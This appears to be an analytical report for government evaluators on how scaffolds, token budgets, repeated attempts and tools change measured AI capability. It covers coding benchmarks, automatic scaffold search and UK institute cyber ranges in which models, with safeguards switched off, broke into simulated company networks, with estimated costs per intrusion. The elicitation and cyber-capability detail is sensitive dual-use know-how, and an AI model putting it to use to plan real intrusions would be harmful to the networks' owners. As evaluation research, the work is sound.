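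Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points. Qwen used 28,142 tokens per solved task with a scaffold called Goose and 1.15 million with OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

The factor of 40 is somewhat suspect. Goose's figure works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. A loop that resends the whole conversation to the model every turn would normally use far more, so Goose may be counting something different. Vats and Golev themselves list token accounting among the likely causes.

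Most of these studies share the weakness of never checking how much the score changes when the same setup is run again. Liu and Han (2026) did check, in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and running the same scaffold again changed just as many.

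On the remaining 447 repairs, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. The scaffold made a larger difference for some weaker models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, whose long replies it cut off and did not continue. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

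*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three open-weight models on 642 repairs. The best and worst of three scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about 96 percent of these tasks, which leaves almost no room for a gap. At that level, even a 2-point gap can matter a good deal over a long chain of tasks.

### Why the results disagree

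Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in two comparisons but not in a third. In Donahue's data, moving the model into Claude Code raised its score on CORE-Bench Hard from 42.2 to 77.8 percent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that it scored 45.9 percent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, an earlier version of the repair benchmark above. METR found no difference. Since all three comparisons included Claude Code, the differing results must come mainly from the tasks and the other scaffolds.

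A weak baseline alone can produce a large gap between scaffolds. In METR's 2024 experiment, two widely used open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's most basic one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Comparing a broken scaffold with a working one shows how much a careless test can miss. For an evaluator who has already checked the set-up, the relevant figure is the difference between two working scaffolds, which is mostly under 5 points in the controlled studies of software repair.

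The categories in these comparisons can also mislead. Donahue describes CORE-Agent, which Claude Code beat on CORE-Bench Hard, as a generic scaffold, but Kapoor and colleagues describe it as written for that benchmark. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a general product beat a specialised scaffold by 35.6 points, and an evaluator could not have avoided the shortfall just by building a scaffold for the task.

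Public scores add a further bias. For some benchmarks, Donahue paired the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring system for each model, which selects for luck and poor engineering as well as for real differences. A study cited by Liu and Han found that ten repeated runs of an unchanged set-up can spread by up to 6 points, so the extremes would differ even if all the scaffolds were equivalent. Small controlled studies can instead miss real differences. With 45 tasks, an experimenter would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so Vats and Golev's 50-task study can't rule out a moderate effect.

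Some of the disagreement disappears when token use and success rate are considered separately. If two scaffolds solve the same share of tasks but one uses far more tokens, Gundlach and colleagues will report a large effect where METR would report none. For a rival state with plenty of chips, a scaffold that uses fewer tokens matters mainly because it allows more attempts, which help if the state has a good answer checker.

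Budgets are rarely equal in every respect. METR gave both scaffolds the same number of tokens, while Vats and Golev gave theirs the same 15 minutes. A limit on steps favours any scaffold that allows several tool calls per step. But extra inference does not fully explain the differences between scaffolds. In Starace's experiment, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, against 9 and 6 for the other two scaffolds, and it was still the worst of the three for Opus.

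The best scaffold depends on the model, which is especially hard for a foreign evaluator to deal with. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one of two web-browsing scaffolds and OpenAI models with the other. Training can create this dependence. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that fine-tuning varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from developing Claude and Claude Code together. The evidence for this is mixed, since Opus 5.5 did only about 2 points better in Claude Code than in competing scaffolds on the larger set of repairs. But a state could train its model in a secret scaffold, and an evaluator with the weights and an ordinary scaffold would then be testing the model in a scaffold it wasn't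 trained to use.

### Whether the gains fade as models improve

If stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, the problem will shrink as models improve. Epoch AI says scaffolds matter most for weaker models. It reports that switching scaffolds moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results on the same benchmark and finds a narrower range of scores for newer Claude models than for older ones.

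In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. For DeepSeek, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger for the mid-strength models and almost gone for the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must reach some threshold of strength before it can use a complicated scaffold, while a very strong model can manage many repairs without one.

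The opposite claim is that stronger models gain more from a better scaffold. Donahue plotted his gaps against a general index of model ability and found that they rose slightly with ability. They also rose over time. The points are so scattered that the safest conclusion is only that the gaps did not shrink. Starace predicted smaller gaps for stronger models but found them only on the easier questions. The table shows each source's results, with the gaps between the scaffolds it compared given in percentage points.

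| Tasks | Source | Weaker model | Gap | Stronger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hu and colleagues, from the public leaderboard | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 6.0 | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |
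| GAIA, easier questions | Starace, without faulty runs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| GAIA, harder questions | Starace, without faulty runs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Donahue | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.6 |

Part of the shrinkage in the first rows is arithmetic, because a model that already solves most tasks leaves a scaffold fewer failures to fix. On the leaderboard that Hu and colleagues use, one scaffold that adds tools gains 10.4 points over mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4. Those gains are 22, 21 and 17 percent of the failures left to fix, which is hardly a decline. For another scaffold, OpenHands, the share falls from 29 to 16 percent. So a real decline remains on this benchmark, but it is smaller than the decline in raw points.

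The kind of task matters more. Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one, and on GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended jobs that use existing software projects. The pattern seen in software repair reversed on these tasks. Weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and only the strongest consistently benefited from it. Software repair follows a fairly fixed routine, and Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models on it specifically. The two samples had only 70 and 54 tasks, so individual comparisons could easily be noise.

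The researchers then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran two strong models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Tools for reading and editing files raised the average score by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents with jobs specific to the task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers with general job descriptions lowered the score, and compressing the record of earlier steps lowered it by 4.9 and 3.9 points. All the parts together, including the harmful ones, added 7.4 and 6.2 points.

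The additions in the full scaffold corrected how much Qwen3.7-Max investigated before starting work. When the model had to rebuild a program called jq with the minimal scaffold, it ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, and its version passed 25 percent of the tests. With the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68 percent. In another case, the model ran only 3 such trials with the minimal scaffold and 45 with the full one, and the full scaffold again produced the better result.

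The evidence suggests that gains from scaffolding fade on short, familiar software repairs, but it doesn't establish the same for long tasks with no set routine. The operations that worry governments are more often long tasks of this kind. A 2-point gap on software repairs is therefore not a sound basis for assuming a similar gap on intrusions into unfamiliar networks.

### Scaffolds that models write

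Until recently, building a better scaffold required skilled engineers, so an evaluator's know-how limited its tests. AI models can now do some of this work. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave the job to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent starts with a folder of existing scaffolds, their scores and complete records of their runs. It reads whatever it chooses, works out why attempts failed and writes a new scaffold as a Python program. The system tests that program on a set of search tasks and adds the results to the folder, and the cycle repeats. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. At the end, Lee and colleagues test the best candidates on tasks the agent has never seen.

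Each experiment tested a different model, whose weights never changed. An open-weight OpenAI model averaged 48.6 percent on text classification with the best automatically designed scaffold, against 40.9 percent with the best human-designed one. Its accuracy in predicting criminal charges from case descriptions rose from 29 to 45 percent, and in naming diseases from their symptoms from 77.8 to 86.8 percent. On a chemistry task, the automatic scaffold did slightly worse than the human design. In mathematics, a single scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models that had not been used in the search for it.

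The agent produced better scaffolds when it had detailed records of earlier ones. In text classification, its typical candidate scored 34.6 percent when the agent saw only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, and 50 percent when it saw the full records. An evaluator using a model through an API can collect such records, because the prompts, tool calls and outputs pass through the evaluator's own software.

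*HarnessFlow* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.89 points over a plain scaffold on six benchmarks, and 3.95 points over Meta-Harness. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method in which a model improves its own scaffold without outside help. Different models that began with the same scaffold made completely different changes to it. The best scaffold depends on the model, and these methods help because an evaluator can repeat the search for each new model.

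The expense is modest for a government and comes mainly from running the test several dozen times, although in the most demanding setting a single candidate can generate 10 million tokens of records to examine. Finding suitable tasks may be harder. The search needs an automatic answer checker and practice tasks that resemble the real ones without overlapping them. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work that found limited gains on unseen tasks and warns that overlap makes the improvements look bigger than they are. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) offers a common test for comparing methods, which are hard to rank because researchers have tested each with its own tasks, budget and scoring.

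When a stronger model writes the scaffold, the test may also partly measure that model's ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built scaffolds for the small GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these, it outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4, used without a scaffold, on all four benchmarks. The method worked best where the builder could turn the reasoning into fixed rules, and a scaffold based on human design did better where it could not. Fixed rules do some of the problem-solving in place of the tested model, so if the rival has no builder as good, the score is no longer a safe lower bound on what the rival can do.

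The evaluator is worse off in the opposite situation, where a rival has a stronger unreleased model. The rival can use that model as the builder, draw practice tasks from its own operations, and try far more than 60 candidates. Automatic search lets an evaluator cheaply match, and often surpass, publicly known scaffolds, but it does not show how far a better-equipped search would have got.

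## Experiments that change only the inference budget

An inference budget is easier to vary than a scaffold because it is a single number. An evaluator can keep everything else fixed, let the model use more tokens and plot the score against the number used. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the last score is not the model's maximum. If the score has levelled off, the evaluator may have found the model's limit, or only its limit in this particular setup.

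### How the UK institute ran its tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several studies of this kind. The main one, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It ran five of the benchmarks on six models, three each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The newest of the six dates from March 2026, so all six are older than today's leading models.

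Two of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and TerminalBench (a set of command-line tasks), involve software. FrontierMath has very hard mathematical problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations in which the model's answers are graded against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, collected with nearly the same method and an overlapping set of models. One is a collection of 71 short "capture-the-flag" exercises, and the other is a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

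Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold, with three techniques that let it use a large budget.

The first was the larger budget itself. Each attempt at the five main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times common defaults. The limit was 50 million on the cyber exercises and up to 100 million on The Last Ones. These totals include everything the model reads as well as what it writes, so the whole conversation counts again at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues equate a limit of 250 turns on SWE-bench Pro with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 tokens a turn. A budget of 10 million tokens therefore allows much less new reasoning than it seems to.

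The second technique was context compaction, which Codex also uses. The model's own summary replaced earlier turns once the prompt passed 130,000 tokens.

Finally, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine that answer or try a different approach. In half the attempts, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), which amounts to giving the model a perfect answer checker. To avoid paying for repeated answers, a second model read the submissions and ended the attempt if three or more in a row meant the same thing. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

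The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved once a right answer appears, even if the model does not identify it as right and later replaces it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The curves therefore show what a system could achieve if something outside the model picked out the right answer.

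The points at low budgets also come from the long attempts. The score at 1 million tokens is the share of attempts that had already succeeded by then. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might work faster, so the curves may exaggerate how much a small budget lowers the score.

### Where more tokens helped

The table compares the usual published budget for each main benchmark with the study's budget. Gains are averaged across models and given in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

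| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

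McFadyen and colleagues conclude from the gains that raising the two software benchmarks' budgets beyond their usual levels would improve scores little, which is misleading for TerminalBench. Its budget grew by only 37 percent, while FrontierMath's grew tenfold, and in proportion to that growth, scores on the two benchmarks rose at similar rates. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the budget limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work, starts from a lower baseline and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens.

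SWE-bench Pro scores seem to flatten as the budget grows. METR likewise found that Claude Code hardly improved with a larger budget. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gains varied widely between models.

All ten models kept improving on the short cyber exercises as the budget rose to the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI had already seen this pattern in an earlier study with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same amount.

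On a logarithmic curve, costs rise steeply but from a low base. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If this trend continued, which nobody has shown, another 25 percentage points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 an attempt at the same average price per token. A state that wanted to get into one particular network could easily afford this.

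Published scores rarely allow this kind of calculation. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks and found that 42 give no token limit. A government reading a rival company's announcement usually cannot tell which point on the curve the score represents.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI also asked how the tokens a model needs depend on the length of the task. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber exercises, it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relation is a power law,

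tokens needed ≈ k × (human time)^a,

where k is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With a = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with a = 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. Because the points are the cheapest successes, AISI suggests that the work itself sets the minimum, and not just wasteful use of tokens. Individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend.

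AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These rise much faster than the fitted power law. Under that law, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a task that takes a 40-hour week at most 2,400 times as many. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and until it does, the round figures are a poor basis for estimating how many tokens a rival would need for a long operation.

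Even with that uncertainty, a fixed budget clearly affects long tasks first. The Last Ones, for example, is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that would take an expert about 20 hours. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular scored models by how far along the chain they got. No model that AISI tested completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million and recorded only complete attacks would have seen only failures, however many times they repeated the test. Counting completed steps would have shown the models' partial progress.

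With up to 100 million tokens, three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, were still improving when the budget ran out. Of the other two, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low level, and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off near the top. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* adds that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

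The budget also changes a model's time horizon. AISI measures the horizon on its short cyber exercises at 80 percent success, whereas METR uses 50 percent. For one recent model, this horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the leading models of the time, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI estimates these horizons from a fitted curve, so the longer ones are less certain than they look.

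Increasing the token budget twentyfold made the horizon six or seven times as long. If the tokens a task needs were proportional to the time it takes a human, and models failed only by running out of tokens, the horizon would have become twenty times as long. The models must also have been failing in ways that more tokens did not fix.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the budget. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's horizon trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, using the smaller budget and a somewhat longer period. If the trend were 60 percent steeper than that, the horizon would double every 2.9 months. A government that tracks a rival's models with a small fixed token budget would underestimate both their capabilities and their rate of improvement.

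### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use a budget of 10 million tokens serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, in ten attempts of 1 million each. A long attempt gives the model time to investigate and correct mistakes. Parallel attempts give it fresh starts, and the gain from these follows the formula for repeated sampling as long as the short attempts have any chance of success.

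McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones by dividing the same total budget among one, two, five or ten attempts. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts scored higher on average than one long attempt on all five main benchmarks. The gain was 28.3 points on HealthBench and 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 6.3 on TerminalBench and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro.

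Splitting a small token budget across several attempts can worsen results, because no attempt gets far enough to succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens, close to the study's limit. The difference probably arises because restarting an exam question loses little work, while restarting a programming task means reading the code and setting up the tests again.

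Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. An evaluator with limited money who learned from older models to make many short attempts would now underestimate some newer ones. A rival with plenty of chips doesn't have to choose, since it can make ten long attempts.

Repeated submission within a single attempt also improved scores on every main benchmark. The gain from the first answer to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, further answers added 25.2 points if the model was told which ones were wrong and 9.3 if it was not. Some of that gain may come from guessing. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent this, but a model can still try every answer when a question has only a few plausible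 ones.

On SWE-bench Pro, feedback raised the gain only from 12.7 to 16.0 points. The models could already run code and see what happened, so feedback added less. Models in AISI's cyber tests also received feedback on whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic, since attackers can usually tell.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, larger budgets often made little difference. According to AISI, many models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors or planned badly over long stretches, and extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. In the tests with Irregular, which gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget, models from November 2025 used the extra tokens better than earlier models did in the same type of scaffold. This suggests the improvement came mainly from the weights.

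McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them. They estimated how each measure changed from the oldest model to the newest. On cyber exercises of average difficulty, the chance that a task was within reach rose by 49 percentage points, and reliability rose by 22 points. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on all except HealthBench.

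Efficiency improved less consistently. On the cyber exercises, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, or two-fifths as many on tasks that every model could solve. They needed two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, and there was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Together these changes make the curve steeper as well as higher. A model that recovers from mistakes can make progress with a second day's worth of tokens that an older model would have used on a dead end. On the cyber exercises, the rate at which success grew with extra tokens rose almost in step with release date, but on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam it hardly changed from one generation to the next. Although newer models do better on average, AISI finds that they do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

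If an evaluator measured how much a larger budget helped last year's public models and added that gain to the score of a rival's new model, the estimate would probably be too low. The error would be largest on the hard tasks that matter most.

### Runs that last for days

Few benchmarks have tasks long enough to use a very large budget. *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI built with METR, is one that does. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original any number of times to see its output. It can also check its own version against some of the tests, but about a third on average are hidden so that a program that only memorises the visible answers will fail. The scaffold is again a simple ReAct loop with compaction.

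Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but still count as failures under the benchmark's strict rule. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to $1–$10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks.

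The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch with 56 percent, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), said the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. Some of the original programs were probably in the models' training data, which may inflate these results. But the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

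These results do not isolate the effect of the budget, because they do not compare the same model at several limits, but they do show how easily a limit can go unnoticed. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard now allows each attempt 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so it would cut off a run like the 19-day one 12 days early.

AISI's most recent result supports a similar conclusion, with costs given in dollars. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and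 took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

With a limit of $150 a run, an evaluator would have recorded at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes as failures. With the $10 limit of many software benchmarks, the evaluator would almost certainly have recorded no successes, even though the model never failed. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. A state using its own model would not be hindered by safeguards either, but it would face defenders.

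### What a flat curve means

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2).

The slope is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve is described as flat if its slope is below 1 point. A model on a flat curve could still gain up to 0.3 points each time the tokens double. The slope is also a coarse measure when a benchmark is small. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts under each condition, and one late success among them is enough to produce a slope of 5.5.

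HealthBench has the flattest curves in the study. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, though the limit was more than 600 times higher. This does not provide strong evidence that extra inference fails to help with medical questions, because almost none of the attempts came near the limit, and most of the flat line represents tokens that the models never used. Every attempt without feedback, and 99.5 percent of those with feedback, ended because the model had started to repeat itself.

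When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten fresh attempts, without changing the model's weights, the share of HealthBench tasks on which it reached a fixed pass mark rose from 50 to 78 percent. Part of that rise may come from grading errors. The small model that graded the answers often disagreed with stronger graders, and was sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh. A task counts as passed if any of the ten attempts reaches the mark, so each extra attempt adds another chance of a generous grade. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grading errors cancel out, but that is true of an average score, not of this measure.

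Results on Humanity's Last Exam are cleaner evidence that the test protocol can make performance level off as the token budget grows. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4's performance levelled off before the 5-million-token limit, but it was still improving at the limit when the scaffold identified its wrong answers. An evaluator without an answer checker would therefore have found a plateau where a rival with one would have found continued improvement.

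Other flat curves do seem to reflect the model's own limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made little progress on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens, while newer models in the same tests kept advancing. The method evidently allowed further progress, so Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't make any more. On HealthBench every model levelled off early, so no such comparison is possible, and the cause could be the models' knowledge, the grading or the scaffold. Even when another model does keep improving, the comparison isn't conclusive, because the best scaffold differs from model to model.

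McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold, left out more elaborate methods such as branching searches guided by a checker, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra inference can achieve. They write that weak gains in their study do not rule out larger ones with other scaffolds, tools or ways of dividing the budget. AISI's shorter publications sometimes use bolder language, such as estimating "performance ceilings". The institute is now trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

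That check would show an evaluator when further spending on the same set-up is pointless, but it would not establish a limit on what the rival can do. A flat curve is better evidence of such a limit if it stays flat when the evaluator removes the rule that stops repetitive attempts, adds fresh starts, supplies feedback and switches to a second good scaffold. Each of these changes takes little work compared with building a new benchmark, and on present evidence evaluators should try the first three before claiming that a model has reached its limit.

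## Tools, retrieval and data that only a state holds

Fresh starts and feedback give a model more chances to use what it already knows. They can't supply a fact missing from its training data, or a measurement it can't make by looking at a picture. Tools can supply both, and how much they add depends on the job they do. A search engine supplies knowledge, while a calculator or physics simulator does the computation itself. A proof checker tests answers, which makes a larger inference budget useful.

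Relevant knowledge and better checking can both make a system's accepted answers more reliable, but knowledge also reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.001, and the answer checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. About 9 percent of accepted answers are then right. A document that raises the success rate to 0.1 brings that share to 92 percent, and the system accepts its first answer after about 9 attempts. If the system instead gets a checker that accepts only 0.01 percent of wrong answers, the share rises to 91 percent, but the first accepted answer comes after about 900 attempts. Better checking is therefore worth most to a state that can run many attempts.

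### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives three models' scores on several benchmarks, with and without tools. The benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam and Chartography, which has 100 questions about specialised charts such as wind roses and survival curves. In BenchCAD, the model is given pictures of a machine part and writes a program that draws it. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together, so 1 is a perfect copy. GDP.pdf has 100 professional questions about long documents, and its score is the share of grading criteria an answer meets. Each cell shows the score without tools, then with them.

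| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (%) | 60.9 → 65.0 | 57.8 → 63.8 | 56.6 → 63.6 |
| Chartography (%) | 42.6 → 86.2 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 |
| BenchCAD (0 to 1) | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf (%) | 85.4 → 85.1 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 83.4 → 85.5 |

On Chartography, giving Fable 5.1 a workspace for running code and a program for cropping images doubled its score. Answers must fall within a range set by experts, so the model has to read the image precisely. It does this badly on its own, and code that measures positions in the image is presumably more precise. Anthropic also finds that working on the image with code can cost much less than additional reasoning.

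BenchCAD comes closer to a test of checking. With tools, the model can draw its own part, compare it with the pictures and correct the program. Scores rise substantially with more inference, especially when the model can inspect its drafts in this way. The same workspace also lets the model compute dimensions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking.

On GDP.pdf, the tools made little difference to Fable 5.1's score and may have lowered it by a fraction of a point. The model had the documents with and without tools, so the tools gave it no new information. The gain was also small on ArXivMath, a set of 49 recent research-level problems. Anthropic gave each problem four times to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. The scores work out to 179 right answers out of 196 without tools and 184 with them. But the model already got about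 nine in ten right without tools, so it had little room to improve, and some of the source papers may have been in its training data.

The table shows that the gain from tools varies between models, even among three from the same company, so an evaluator can't reliably measure it once and add it to every score obtained without tools. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by 3 with them. On BenchCAD, Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 0.01 without tools, but Opus 5 leads by 0.146 with them. An evaluator could not have predicted from the two BenchCAD scores without tools which model could make better use of a workspace.

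Theorem provers are the clearest example of a tool that checks a model's work. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language that lets a program verify every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Undetected errors would normally accumulate over a run that long, but a proof checker rejects a faulty step as soon as the model submits it. Anthropic did not run the job without a checker for comparison, and such a comparison would probably mean little, because nobody could trust the unchecked result.

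### Search and retrieval

Tools raised Fable 5.1's score on Humanity's Last Exam by only 4 points. The tools were web search, a program for fetching pages and the ability to run code, so the gain combines the effects of retrieving information and running computations. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, which gained 17.3 points, from 42.7 percent without tools to 60.0 percent with them. The American model's lead is 18 points without tools and 5 with them.

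Tools fixed about 30 percent of the DeepSeek model's failures and about 10 percent of Fable 5.1's, so ceiling effects don't explain why the DeepSeek model gained more. Perhaps it knows less and search fills the gaps. Or the tests may have differed, since DeepSeek did not describe its tools and each company tested its own model. Either way, an American agency that judged the DeepSeek model by its score without tools would have thought it much further behind than it is in use.

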